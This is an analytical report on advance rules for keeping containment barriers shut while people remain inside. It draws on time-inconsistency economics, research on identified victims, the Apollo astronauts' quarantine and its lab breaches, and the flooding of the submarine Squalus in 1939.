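# Containment rules that require leaving people inside: Apollo, submarines, laboratories, Ebola and AI shutdown

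## What it means to decide in advance to leave people inside

Some plans for containing a hazard work only if a barrier stays shut while people are still behind it. For example, a ship's compartment is flooding below the waterline, and a sailor outside has orders to close its watertight door. The sailor can hear three shipmates still inside. If the door stays open for them, the water may spread from compartment to compartment until the ship sinks with everyone aboard. Someone wrote the order on land, perhaps years earlier, with no particular shipmates in mind.

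Several fields have rules for such moments, but their vocabularies differ, so this report defines its own terms. *Containment* means keeping a hazard (a microbe, water, fire, prisoners, an AI system) behind a barrier. The *insiders* are the people who are behind the barrier, or depend on what is behind it, when someone decides whether to shut or open it. A *precommitment* is a decision that people take in advance and make hard to reverse, so that they or their successors will carry it out. A *no-rescue rule* is a rule, set in advance, that the barrier stays shut even if insiders will die. Such a rule is a weak precommitment if it is only a written order that any officer can countermand. An *escape clause* is a written exception that lets someone open the barrier in stated circumstances, such as when pumps are holding the water level steady.

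### Three situations that look alike

Arguments about no-rescue rules often run together situations that call for different remedies.

In a *clear case*, keeping the barrier shut is plainly the best choice in the moment as well as in advance. If opening the door will sink the ship and drown the three shipmates along with everyone else, opening it saves nobody. The sailor needs training and a working door, and a precommitment would add nothing.

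In a *temptation case*, keeping the barrier shut is still best, but those in charge will want to open it. The insiders are *identified lives*, known people in danger, while opening the barrier would slightly raise the risk to each member of the population outside. The balance of lives is the same as when the rule was written, but someone now has to apply the rule within earshot of the insiders. A precommitment protects the decision from that person's distress.

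In an *incentive case*, opening really is better once the crisis has come, but being known to open invites more crises. Suppose that in each crisis three insiders die if the barrier stays shut, while opening it causes one expected death outside. Opening is then better by two lives in any single crisis. But suppose also that an authority known to stay shut faces one crisis in ten years, because nobody gains by starting one, while an authority known to open faces ten. Over the decade, three people die under the authority that stays shut and an expected ten die under the one that opens.

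Only the incentive case is *time inconsistency* in the strict sense, where the plan that is best to announce is no longer the one the planner prefers when the time comes to act. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave the idea its standard form, using the example of a flood plain. Suppose society does best if nobody builds houses there, but once houses exist it does best to pay for flood defences. If people knew that the government would never build dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. Because they know it will, they build on the flood plain unless a law forbids it, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* retells the example as one of rescue. A "no bailout, period" rule would leave flood victims on their own, but the public has seen earlier governments help after floods and discounts any promise not to do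 so again.

The government in this story is neither weak nor short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker weighs the whole future at every step. The trouble lies in what the policymaker takes as given. In their two-period model the planner chooses policies π₁ and π₂, people choose actions x₁ and x₂, and a fixed social objective S depends on all four. A planner who reaches the second period treats x₁ as settled and picks the best π₂ from there. But people chose x₁ with an eye to what π₂ would be, so the best plan as seen from the start has to count one more effect of π₂:

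(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is how much people's early choices respond to the later policy. The bracket is how much those choices matter to society, directly and through what people do next. If either is zero, doing what is best at each moment is also the best plan. Otherwise, the planner does better by following a rule.

The first factor is the important one for containment. Neither water in a compartment nor a microbe is affected by what anyone expects the sailor to do, so a no-rescue rule cannot deter such hazards, and any case for it has to rest on temptation. People do respond to expectations, so an argument from incentives requires someone who can cause or avoid a crisis based on what they expect to happen at the barrier. It also requires evidence that their expectations change what they do. In the invented example, if crises came once in ten years regardless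 of the authority's reputation, firmness would lose two lives without preventing any crises.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described tactics for binding oneself whose essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". People may threaten an act that they would not want to carry out when the time came. Such a threat deters only if they have arranged to be forced to carry it out, and the more certain that is, the less often the act has to be carried out. Schelling's examples include time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs announcing that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock. He also suggested, as a perhaps impractical idea, a law that would immediately confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to extort.

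Two of Schelling's points apply to writing a no-rescue rule. First, a commitment sacrifices flexibility needlessly unless the other side can see it, so a secret rule may steady a frightened officer but cannot discourage anyone from starting a crisis. Second, visible loopholes weaken a threat, because once it has failed to deter, both parties would rather not see it carried out and will look for a way around it. An escape clause therefore weakens a rule meant to deter people, even if nobody ever invokes it. When the hazard is water or a microbe, there is no deterrent to weaken, but people under pressure may stretch the clause to cover cases it was not meant for.

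### A worked threshold

How sure must one be that there is nothing dangerous behind the barrier before opening it? Suppose three insiders will die unless the barrier opens, and will live if it does. The hazard is present with probability p. If it is present, it escapes on opening with probability 0.5, and an escape kills a million people. Opening then saves three lives at a cost of p × 0.5 × 1,000,000 expected deaths. The two sides balance at

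p = 3 / (0.5 × 1,000,000) = 0.000006

On a bare count of lives, then, opening is right only if p is below 6 in a million.

If p is 1 in 1,000, which most people would call a remote possibility, opening the barrier causes 500 expected deaths to save three people. The chance of an escape is 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000, so in 99.95% of cases three people walk out and nothing bad follows. Observers who judge by results will praise the official who opened the barrier, and will say of the one who kept it shut that three people died for nothing. They will nearly always be right that opening it did no harm, or would have done none, but opening it was still the wrong decision given the risk. A rescue that turned out well is therefore very weak evidence that the rescue was wise.

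The threshold depends heavily on how many people the escaped hazard would kill. If it would kill a thousand, opening is right as long as p is at most 6 in 1,000. If it would kill a hundred, the limit is 6%. An officer on the spot may well be able to tell a 2% risk from a 20% one, but nobody can make such distinctions between risks measured in millionths.

The calculation leaves out consent. It treats insiders who knew and accepted the rule the same as people trapped by accident, who have a stronger complaint. It also leaves out what an authority owes to three people it ordered inside but does not owe to strangers. One crude way to include this duty is to count each insider as several outsiders, but that changes the result less than one might expect. A weight of ten raises the threshold to 60 in a million. At p = 1 in 1,000, each insider would have to count as about 167 outsiders for opening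 to break even. Someone who thinks a promise of rescue is binding regardless of the numbers will reject this way of counting altogether, and the calculation cannot show that they are wrong.

When officials are unsure of p, a single decision should rest on its average, weighted by how likely they think each value is. An official who is 99% sure that p is zero, and gives the remaining 1% to the view that p is 1 in 1,000, has an average of 10 in a million and should keep the barrier shut. That result is uncomfortable, because three people would die on a faint suspicion. If officials faced this choice 100,000 times, 300,000 insiders would die, and on average only one of the barriers would have had a real threat behind it. The policy would still save more people than it killed, because opening that one barrier would cause 500,000 expected deaths, but only if the estimate of 10 in a million was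 about right. If the true figure was 1 in a million, the policy would have killed far more people than it saved. This uncertainty is a strong reason to look for information before deciding. If the insiders can last an hour and a test takes an hour, the test should come first.

### Identified and statistical lives

Temptation cases assume that people in charge will give too much weight to the insiders they know about. The contrast between known individuals and statistical lives goes back to Schelling's 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". The essay introduced the term "value of statistical life" and turned the discussion from individual lives to risks, according to *Retrospectives*, Banzhaf's (2014) history of the concept. Schelling remarked that the public will flood the post office with coins for a six-year-old who needs an operation, but will barely notice a tax shortfall that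 lets hospitals decline and causes a few more preventable deaths.

In *Bentham in a box*, an essay on how health planners assess new technology, the medical ethicist Albert Jonsen (1986) named the pull towards the known patient the "rule of rescue". *The rule of rescue* (McKie and Richardson, 2003) defines it as "the imperative people feel to rescue identifiable individuals facing avoidable death", and describes how it conflicts with cost-effectiveness analysis. Despite its name, the rule describes what people feel, and whether they ought to act on that feeling is a separate question.

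Experimenters have mostly tested the idea with donations. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), Small and Loewenstein found that people were more likely to give to a poor family when told that the family had already been chosen than when told that it would be chosen later, although they knew nothing about the family in either case. Jenni and Loewenstein had earlier proposed that people care more about saving a large share of a group, and that an identified victim is a group of one, all of whom will die without help, as *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* summarises. Small and Loewenstein doubted this and thought that a definite person provokes a stronger emotional response whatever the size of the group. Both explanations apply to three people behind a door, since they are definite people and make up the whole group at risk.

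The identifiable victim effect has not held up well. A meta-analysis of 41 studies by Lee and Feeley (2016), *The identifiable victim effect*, found an average correlation of r = .05, so identifying the victim explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly with single victims, or with features such as a photograph of a child in poverty. Maier and colleagues later repeated a well-known 2007 experiment and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, puts the share of variation explained in that replication at .000, with an upper bound of .003. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports on a review by Bekkers and colleagues in which the effect did not appear in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal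 accepts before anyone knows the results.

The sailor at the door may still feel for the people behind it. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that details about a child changed participants' feelings even when they did not increase the amount participants would give. Small donations to strangers are also a poor model for keeping a barrier shut while people call from behind it. Evidence from life-and-death choices is scarcer but a little more relevant. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between two gambles, each with about 75 expected deaths. When one gamble offered a chance that nobody would die, choices split about evenly. When the researchers added one identified victim to that gamble, only 34% chose it, though expected deaths rose by just half a life. Part of that shift may come from losing the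 chance of zero deaths, which many participants had found attractive.

*Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments*, a study of group discussions in a publicly funded health system, offers another hint. Participants could discuss withholding treatments in general terms, but became readier to make an exception when they heard about individual patients, even fictitious ones. A no-rescue rule is likewise written in general terms and later applied to particular people. Critics cited in *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* point out that everyone is a statistical victim at the level of policy, because the future patients have not yet been identified. The same is true of the people who will be inside when a no-rescue rule is applied.

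The temptation to rescue insiders may not come mainly from their being identified. *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* (Erlandsson et al., 2023), a review, describes experiments in which people chose between medical projects. They strongly preferred helping three statistical patients to helping one identified patient when the two options were presented side by side. But 70.2% chose to save one relative over three unknown patients, and 79.7% chose four patients now over six in the future. Insiders are often the colleagues or friends of whoever controls the barrier, and they are dying now, while the people outside are strangers who may die later. Closeness and immediacy are therefore probably better reasons to expect temptation than the research on named victims. None of these experiments set a handful of lives against a small chance of losing a million, though, so we have to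 look to the historical record to judge how strong the temptation is at a real barrier.

### The entry problem

Many barriers have people behind them who were asked to go in to nurse, repair or guard. They may refuse to go in if they know that nobody will fetch them out. This is the entry problem. On the flood plain, a firm refusal to rescue does good by keeping people away, but here it can keep away the people on whom the containment depends.

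An authority can promise to rescue the people it recruits, but that promise is time inconsistent. Once the recruits are inside and the hazard is loose among them, the authority may prefer to keep the barrier shut. Kydland and Prescott describe the same problem with patents. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone use it freely, but fewer people would invent if they expected that, so governments bind themselves to protect patents. Schelling uses a corporation's "right" to be sued to show why being bound can help. The right looks like a burden once a lawsuit arrives, but without it nobody would have lent the corporation money or signed a contract with it. Similarly, an authority that could not be held to a promise of rescue would have trouble recruiting.

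An authority can therefore face two conflicting precommitments, one to keep the barrier shut and one to bring its people home. It can try to reduce the conflict by offering high pay, good medical care inside, or an escape clause that is safe but still valuable to recruits. It can also hide the no-rescue rule from recruits until they are inside. That fills the posts, at least the first time, but the people who take them have not agreed to be left there.

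## The quarantine of the Apollo astronauts, 1969–1971

When three American astronauts returned from the Moon in July 1969, NASA quarantined them for three weeks in case they had brought back living organisms. It later did the same with the crews of Apollo 12 and Apollo 14. Hardly anyone at NASA expected to find such organisms, but nobody could say what they would do to people, crops or the sea if they did exist. NASA therefore had to build a barrier against an unknown hazard and decide in advance what to do if someone behind that barrier was dying.

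*Back contamination* means bringing organisms from another world to Earth. The Space Science Board of the US National Academy of Sciences raised the danger with NASA in February 1960, according to *Lunar Receiving Laboratory Project History* (Mangus and Larsen, 2004). In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that lunar explorers would bring back organisms that could destroy life on Earth, according to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001). Sagan was thinking of measles and smallpox, which had killed millions in populations not previously exposed to them, and no one on Earth would have been exposed to a lunar microbe. Scientists of the time thought quarantine was necessary but likely to fail eventually, the historian Dagomar Degroot explains in DT Next's *Cosmic luck*, a reprint of a 2023 New York Times report. They hoped to delay an organism's escape until someone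 found a countermeasure.

NASA's engineers in Houston had been planning only a small clean room for packing Moon rocks. That changed in late 1965, when NASA agreed to give the US Public Health Service a leading role and the Surgeon General proposed a joint board. The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination began work in 1966 with eleven members. Five came from NASA, three, including the chairman, from the Public Health Service, and one each from the departments of agriculture and the interior and the Academy of Sciences. Under its charter, the committee had to protect public health, agriculture and the lunar samples while compromising Apollo operations as little as possible. Formally it only reviewed and approved NASA's plans, but NASA's managers believed they could not fly the first landing without satisfying it, so in principle it had considerable leverage.

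### From the Moon to release

The committee required at least 21 days of quarantine, counted from the crew's departure from the Moon. It chose that length because most disease agents on Earth cause symptoms within 21 days of exposure, as Johnston, Dietlein and Berry (1975) explain in *Biomedical Results of Apollo*, NASA's medical history of the programme. A lunar organism might have taken longer, but the planners had only diseases on Earth to go by.

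Containment began on the lunar surface. The astronauts brushed dust from their suits and scraped their boots on the lander's footpad. They vacuumed the lander before crossing to the command module, the capsule that would take them home. On the way, the capsule's air system filtered the cabin air, which NASA expected to remove virtually all the remaining dust.

After the capsule splashed down in the Pacific on 24 July, swimmers fitted a flotation collar and withdrew upwind. Another swimmer, in protective clothing, briefly opened the hatch and passed in three isolation garments with masks. The astronauts put these on, closed the ventilation valves, climbed out into a raft and shut the hatch. The swimmer sponged them down with an iodine solution. A helicopter took them to the aircraft carrier USS Hornet, where they walked into the Mobile Quarantine Facility, a converted travel trailer. Fans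 kept the air pressure inside lower than outside, so that any leak would draw air in, and filters cleaned the outgoing air. The recovery team sank the rafts and the cleaning equipment at sea.

A doctor and an engineer shared the trailer with the crew. It travelled by ship to Hawaii, by cargo plane to Houston and by truck to the Lunar Receiving Laboratory, a building of 7,700 square metres that NASA had built for the purpose. Twelve support staff, including five laboratory technicians, three stewards and a press officer, had moved into its living quarters a week earlier, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions (Compton, 1989). Doctors took the astronauts' temperature and pulse every day. Michael Collins said "I want out" when a debriefing turned to life in the laboratory.

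Elsewhere in the building, technicians exposed mice, fish, oysters, plants and other organisms to lunar material and watched for disease. They handled the samples through gloves set into gastight cabinets and a vacuum chamber, which formed the first barrier. The surrounding rooms formed the second barrier, and fans also kept these below outside pressure. Staff sterilised all waste before it left.

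The committee reviewed the early test results and agreed to release the crew at 1 a.m. on 11 August, a day earlier than planned. Compton writes that the astronauts walked out at 9 p.m. on the 10th because they did not want to stay longer than they had to. The biological tests still had weeks to run, because NASA held the samples for 50 to 80 days. The committee asked for medical surveillance of the crew until the tests were complete, but if the mice had started dying in late August, the astronauts would already have been among the public.

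Apollo 12 followed the same procedure in November 1969. In January 1970 the committee recommended ending the quarantine of crews because two missions had found nothing. The Space Science Board wanted to keep it for Apollo 13 because that mission, unlike the first two, was bound for a highland site, but the crew never landed on the Moon. NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because the crew would bring back a deep core sample, and ended it in April 1971, as Compton records.

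### Opening the capsule at sea

The recovery plan had a gap in containment from the start, because the crew left a possibly contaminated capsule in the open ocean. To avoid this, the ship's crane could have lifted the sealed capsule on board with the astronauts inside, and they could have walked to the trailer through a plastic tunnel. The managers of landing operations rejected this, Compton writes, because the crew might be hurt if the crane dropped the capsule. By October 1966 the committee was satisfied that filters would clean the cabin air on the way home. That left the astronauts themselves as the likely carriers, so the plan was for them to wear isolation garments.

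The dispute resumed in late 1968. Committee members objected that the capsule would open its vents once it reached the atmosphere, and again asked that the crew stay sealed inside until the ship had retrieved them. NASA replied that a sealed crew might suffocate, or drown if the capsule took on water. Wolf Vishniac, the biologist who represented the Academy of Sciences on the committee, complained to the Academy's president that Apollo was moving too fast for anyone to stop and that the quarantine was being disregarded as a result, but the committee gave way to NASA. John Hodge, who led NASA's inspection of the laboratory before the first landing, took the design of the system seriously. But Mangus and Larsen report that he told an interviewer "it was really kind of a game" once the crew had left the capsule in the water.

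The garments were a poor substitute for a sealed capsule. The Apollo 11 crew found salt water inside theirs, which suggests that the garments leaked. They were also so hot that NASA replaced them on later missions with light coveralls and masks that filtered only exhaled air.

By the threshold formula in the previous section, whether opening the capsule was a mistake, given what people knew in 1969, depends on how many lives it would save and how many it would lose if the hazard were real. Suppose that lifting a sealed capsule had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all three astronauts. Opening it at sea would then save an average of 0.003 lives. Suppose also that opening it would give a dangerous organism, if one were aboard, a 50% chance of escaping, and that an escape would kill a million people. Opening the capsule would then be right only if the chance that such an organism was aboard was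 below 6 in a billion. If the three astronauts were certain to die unless someone let them out, the limit would be a thousand times higher. These numbers are invented, and the combined risk from the crane, suffocation and drowning may have been well above 1 in 1,000. Even so, opening the capsule required far more confidence that the Moon was lifeless than a rescue from certain death would have, and the decision applied on every mission.

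### Two rules for the people inside

NASA's planners worked from six written guidelines. The first was to assume that dangerous, replicating microorganisms existed on the Moon, and the second was to put the preservation of human life ahead of the quarantine. Johnston and colleagues explain that the planners thought the probability of lunar life was extremely low. They considered it high enough to justify a quarantine programme, but not to justify an avoidable death to keep the quarantine intact. Typical situations in which saving lives could require breaking quarantine were a capsule sinking after splashdown and a major fire in the living quarters.

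Under the same guideline, doctors were to treat serious illness inside the laboratory as far as they could, in quarters equipped for minor surgery. But Compton writes that if a crew member or one of the support staff had become critically ill or injured, "the quarantine would have been broken" and the patient taken to the nearest suitable hospital, whether or not the doctors recognised the cause.

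According to Degroot, the laboratory's technicians had to agree that they would not try to break out of quarantine if lunar material contaminated them, and that their next of kin would not claim their bodies if they died. If an organism got through the inner barriers and threatened to leave the building, NASA had vague plans for guards to seal the laboratory at gunpoint, and possibly to bury it under earth and concrete. Mangus and Larsen also mention the burial plan, which they say meant "sacrificing the lives of those still inside".

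All these rules could have applied to the same person. A technician with a torn glove would have gone to live with the astronauts, bound by a promise not to leave, but would still have gone to hospital if critically ill. The promise bound the people inside, but officials outside could still open the door. Only the burial plan ruled out rescue, and such a vague plan is a very weak precommitment. Someone would still have had to decide when to apply it, and in August 1969 the people inside included three of the most famous men in the world.

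NASA did make it less likely that anyone would face the choice. Wright's *Apollo 11 Impact on the Occupational Medicine Program* describes how the Houston centre screened everyone who might have to work behind the barrier, partly because a serious illness there would either break the quarantine or force a doctor to go in and stay. The centre's dispensary performed more than 900 examinations on over 600 people, and the laboratory barred pregnant employees and anyone taking medication. Choosing people who are unlikely to need rescue is an easy way to protect a barrier without requiring anyone to abandon them.

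According to Degroot, at least two scientists, Sagan and the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal, saw the problem with the medical exception. If a lunar organism made an astronaut gravely ill, NASA would move him to a hospital, releasing the very person the quarantine most needed to contain. NASA kept the rule. Compton, however, remarks that no one seems to have contested the decision, and that this may indicate how small people really thought the risk was.

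The exception also conflicted with the committee's rules for ending the quarantine. According to Compton, those rules required a diagnosis if an astronaut's health changed. The crew could leave if the cause was a familiar organism or was not infectious. If the doctors could find no cause, the question went to a NASA medical team, and doubtful results could mean a longer stay. A mild unexplained illness was therefore a reason to keep an astronaut in quarantine, even though the exception made a critical one a reason to release him.

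### What the medical exception implied

Suppose one astronaut will die in the laboratory but live if moved to a hospital. As before, assume that if he carries a dangerous lunar organism, moving him gives it an even chance of escaping and killing a million people. Moving him is then right only if the chance that he carries such an organism is below 2 in a million. If the organism would kill half of the roughly 3.6 billion people alive at the time, the limit falls to about 1 in a billion. The limit is lower still if the hospital would only improve his chances of survival.

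The relevant probability is the one at the moment of decision, when the astronaut is already critically ill. Unlike the other emergencies that NASA's guideline covered, an unexplained illness is evidence about microbes, and possibly strong evidence. A fire in the living quarters, for example, would have given the planners no reason to change their initial probability.

How strongly a critical illness points to a lunar organism depends on how often healthy astronauts fall critically ill from ordinary causes. If the chance of that is 1 in 2,000 over three weeks, and a dangerous lunar organism would make its host critically ill half the time, the illness is a thousand times more likely with the organism than without it. A planner who had put the probability of such an organism at 1 in a million should then raise it to about 1 in 1,000. To stay below the limit of 2 in a million after the illness,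 the planner would have had to start below 2 in a billion. If doctors had already ruled out appendicitis, a heart attack and the known infections, the increase would be larger and the starting probability would have to be even lower.

Some people at NASA may have been that sure. Charles Berry, who directed medical research and operations in Houston and sat on the committee, recalled that NASA had given him the job of saying it would not bring back a "lunar plague". James Dawson, an engineer who worked on the laboratory's vacuum system, said the engineers felt they were wasting a lot of time on a legal requirement. Both recollections are in Mangus and Larsen's history.

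### Breaches in the laboratory

The laboratory had trouble well before the first samples arrived. Hodge's inspectors listed 140 deficiencies in December 1968, and during a simulation the following March containment failed in every laboratory in the building and all the mice died, according to Degroot. Some advisers wanted to use a live pathogen to check the barriers for leaks. The director of the Houston centre and Berry objected, Berry on ethical as well as scientific grounds, and NASA certified the building without such a test.

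Four accidents during the first two landing missions stand out.

| Date | What happened | People who entered quarantine as a result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July 1969 | A photo technician got lunar dust on one hand from a film magazine, which the astronaut Buzz Aldrin had let fall on the Moon | None according to Compton, who has the technician already in quarantine; six according to Degroot |
| 1 August 1969 | A glove ruptured in the vacuum system | 2 |
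| 5 August 1969 | An autoclave, used for sterilising equipment, leaked | 4 |
| Late 1969 (Apollo 12) | A technician's glove tore | 11, according to Degroot |

Degroot's dates for the two August accidents each differ from Compton's by a day. Degroot also lists smaller failures, including a leaking sample bag on 27 July, a cabinet glove that ripped on a quail cage on 28 July, another glove punctured by an instrument on 2 August, and a sudden equalisation of pressure in the vacuum chamber on 3 August. DT Next reports that 24 workers were exposed in the weeks after Apollo 11's return.

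Johnston and colleagues describe the breaks as infrequent and maintain that the biological containment of crew and samples never failed. The accidents partly support them, because when a glove tore and people noticed, those exposed did go into quarantine, which served as a second barrier. But this worked only if somebody reported the accident. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), a study of how to handle rocks from Mars, found that many breaches went unreported. Much of the staff thought it obvious that the Moon was sterile. They also knew that NASA had opened the capsule at sea, and saw less point in strict precautions in Houston afterwards. The exception made for the astronauts' safety thus also weakened the quarantine in Houston, where nobody's life depended on an exception.

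### Would it have held?

The Moon turned out to be lifeless, so no breach could have done any harm, and the missions never tested the containment. People who have studied the same events disagree widely about what would have happened if the Moon had harbored life.

In the closing chapter of NASA's medical history, Berry gave the quarantine "about a 90 percent chance" of containing a lunar organism, had there been one. Bryan Erb, an assistant manager at the laboratory, also thought it reasonably rigorous. The National Research Council judged the quarantine a failure, concluding that any lethal microorganisms in the samples would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston. Degroot's 2023 paper similarly concludes that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed", as quoted in IFLScience's *After Returning From the Moon, the Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined*.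 The historian of science Jordan Bimm called the quarantine "planetary protection security theater", a remark quoted in Nautilus in January 2026.

Berry's figure of 90 percent is hard to defend. Berry, who had been responsible for running the quarantine, offered it as a personal opinion. It is also hard to reconcile with NASA's own procedures. An organism that could live in sea water could have escaped through the open hatch. One that took more than three weeks to cause symptoms could have left with the crew on 10 August. One that made an astronaut critically ill would have left with him in an ambulance, under a rule that Berry's own doctors would have carried out. Any of these organisms might still have been contained, since the filters may have caught nearly everything and a hospital could have isolated the patient. But 90 percent is believable only for an organism that made people noticeably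 ill within three weeks, did not make them critically ill, and could not survive in the ocean.

The Research Council's verdict goes a little too far in the other direction. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, made a more careful claim about the sea. According to IFLScience, he said "we would have been toast" if there had been lunar organisms capable of reproducing in the ocean. An organism that needed a human host might have stayed behind the masks and garments and still been contained when it reached Houston.

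A defender of NASA can reply that this takes a negligible risk far too seriously. The Moon has no air or liquid water, and physical scientists had good reasons in 1969 to think it lifeless, while the danger to three astronauts in a sealed capsule was real. It is also consistent to spend money on a quarantine but refuse to let anyone die for it. Suppose the planners put the chance of a dangerous organism at 1 in 10 million. If it had an even chance of escaping when the barrier was opened, and would then kill a million people, opening the barrier would cause 0.05 expected deaths. Preventing that could justify a laboratory and three weeks of isolation, if one values a life highly enough, but not leaving someone in a burning building.

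This is a good defence of letting people out of a fire or a sinking capsule. It is less convincing for the splashdown plan, because opening the hatch would cause 0.05 expected deaths and, on the earlier figures, prevent 0.003, although a higher estimate of the danger in a sealed capsule would bring the two close. It fails for the unexplained illness, because if the illness makes the organism a thousand times more probable, the expected deaths from moving the patient rise from 0.05 to about 50.

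If an organism had already escaped into the Pacific through the gap in containment, keeping a dying astronaut in Houston would have protected nobody. But for an organism that spread only from person to person, the laboratory was the barrier that mattered, and letting the astronaut out under the medical exception would have broken it.

NASA could have kept most of its promise to the people inside with a narrower escape clause. They could still have left because of fire, injury or any illness with a known, ordinary cause. For an unexplained illness, surgeons would have gone in with their equipment and stayed in quarantine afterwards. Wright's account shows that NASA had already considered sending a doctor in on those terms. Some patients who might have lived in a hospital would have died, so this would have been a no-rescue rule for a few cases, and the astronauts would have had to accept it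 before launch.

### Mars samples and returning crews

Mars is more likely than the Moon to harbor life. When the National Research Council considered how to bring back Martian rocks by robot, it thought a truly rigorous quarantine should be possible because there would be no astronauts whose safety had to come first. It recommended a simple facility and a management structure in which nobody could overrule planetary protection for operational convenience. It also wanted staff to understand the reasons for the quarantine, because orders alone had not been enough in Houston.

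In a 2026 proposal published in the journal *Ambio*, Frederick Moxley, a former Pentagon strategist, and Anthony Ricciardi, a biologist at McGill University who specialises in invasive species, call for a biocontainment laboratory on the Moon. *Protecting Earth From Extraterrestrial Contamination* (Cowing, 2026) summarises their comparison of alien organisms to invasive species, which can destabilise an ecosystem without causing disease in people. According to McGill University, they argue that no laboratory on Earth can guarantee to contain or eradicate an unknown organism after an accident. Robots would examine the samples on the Moon before anyone decided whether to send them to Earth. The proposal is the researchers' own, and NASA has neither approved it nor included it in Artemis, its current programme of lunar missions, according to the science news site Hayadan.

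A laboratory run by robots avoids the Apollo dilemma when only rocks are brought back, because nobody is inside to rescue, but the dilemma would return with a crew. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports a worry that astronauts returning from Mars could carry Earth microbes that had changed during the voyage, in addition to anything they picked up on the planet. NASA already has a precedent for bringing sick astronauts home. In January 2026 it carried out the first medical evacuation from the International Space Station, though no alien organism was in question. A quarantine on the Moon would put a critically ill astronaut days away from a hospital, so choosing between treating the patient and maintaining containment would be harder than it was in Houston, where an ambulance could have reached a hospital within an hour.

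There appears to be no public rule for that case. NASA is now planning a permanent base on the moon, according to SpaceQ's *Researchers propose lunar quarantine to protect Earth ecosystems*. In *Should we store Mars samples on the moon*, a Space.com report from June 2026, Moxley complains that plans for lunar bases include nothing on how to handle planetary protection. If that is right, the plans are very unlikely to specify who would decide whether a dying crew member may leave quarantine.

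## Flooding and fire in submarines and warships

The Apollo quarantine never had to contain a lunar organism. On submarines and warships, flooding and fire are real and visible, and sailors have repeatedly had to decide whether to shut a door with shipmates still behind it.

Steel walls called bulkheads divide a ship's hull into compartments. If one compartment floods, the bulkheads keep the water from spreading as long as every door, hatch, drain and ventilation pipe that passes through them is shut. A ship can usually carry the weight of water in one compartment, but an open door lets the water fill a second. Water on one side can also tilt the ship, and *Principles of Controlling Flooding*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of a US Navy lesson, includes a diagram marking the compartments where flooding would do this. A ship that tilts far enough capsizes or takes in water through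 openings that used to be above the surface.

A submerged submarine has much less spare buoyancy than a surface ship. It weighs about as much as the water it displaces, and its main way to get lighter quickly is to blow the water out of its ballast tanks with compressed air. If more water floods in than the tanks can offset, the boat sinks. After that, the doors determine how much of the boat still has air in it.

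### What the rules cover

On a US warship at sea, the crew keeps most doors and hatches shut even before anything goes wrong. The U.S. Navy's *Supplemental Preliminary Inquiry and Line of Duty Determination* (2017), an inquiry into a collision involving the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, describes the ship's normal state at night. The crew had shut all the interior doors, and all the hatches at the main deck and below, but had left open the scuttles, smaller openings set into the hatches, so that people could move about. When the general quarters alarm sounds, everyone goes to an emergency station, and the crew closes more doors, hatches, scuttles and valves. The officer in charge of damage control then sets a primary and a secondary *boundary*, a first and second line of closed openings around the flood or fire.

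American damage-control guidance also forbids opening a door until the crew know that the space behind it is dry, or so little flooded that the water will not spread. The rule applies whether or not anyone is inside, so it prevents a rescue through the door whenever opening it could spread the flooding. American trainers also warn that ships have sunk because men escaping from damaged areas left doors open behind them, which suggests the trainers are at least as concerned about people fleeing in haste as about people opening doors to save others.

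The Soviet Navy's rules restricted when people in danger could leave their posts. The CIA's *Combat Regulations of the Soviet Navy* (1987) is a translation of part of a secret manual that came into force in January 1983. Article 270 forbids everyone aboard to leave his post in battle or in an accident without permission or an order from a superior. Article 262 applies the same principle to stations contaminated by radiation, toxic agents or germs. A man in a burning compartment therefore needed a superior's approval to leave, and that superior might be several compartments away. Neither article covers a man outside the compartment's closed door. Article 270 provides for saving the crew, along with valuable property and documents, once all means of damage control have failed and the loss of the ship is inevitable.

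The best British evidence is sailors' testimony to a 1939 inquiry about their own conduct. None of these rules specifies how many seconds to wait for someone running towards the door, which is the question that comes up most often in practice.

### Squalus and Thetis, 1939

USS Squalus, a new American submarine, was on a trial dive off the New England coast on the morning of 23 May 1939 when its engine rooms began to flood. The indicator board showed every opening in the hull closed, but the valve that supplied air to the engines was open. The boat sank stern first in 243 feet of water with 59 people aboard.

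Lloyd Maness, a 26-year-old electrician's mate, was responsible for the door between the control room and the compartment behind it. Papers Past's *Chamber Filled with Water*, a news-agency report that appeared in New Zealand four days later, gives his own account. He had partly closed the door when he heard five shipmates cry out, so he held it until they were through and then shut it. He said he realised that there must have been men trapped further aft, but "at such times as this there is no time for sentiment", and that he would not have expected any consideration in their place. Smith, in *USS Squalus (SS-192)*, writes that one of the men aft was Maness's best friend, who was due to marry the following Sunday with Maness as best man. Smith also writes that Maness never spoke publicly about the incident, which cannot be right if the newspaper quoted him accurately.

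Maness could not have waited much longer to close the door. Preble (1939), in *Statement of USS Squalus Survivor, II*, recalled that water was already flowing through it as it closed, and that a man was struggling to shut a ventilation valve above it. According to a salvage account on ibiblio, an estimated 50 tons of water had entered the control room by then. Some of that came through the ventilation pipes, so Maness's pause cannot account for all of it.

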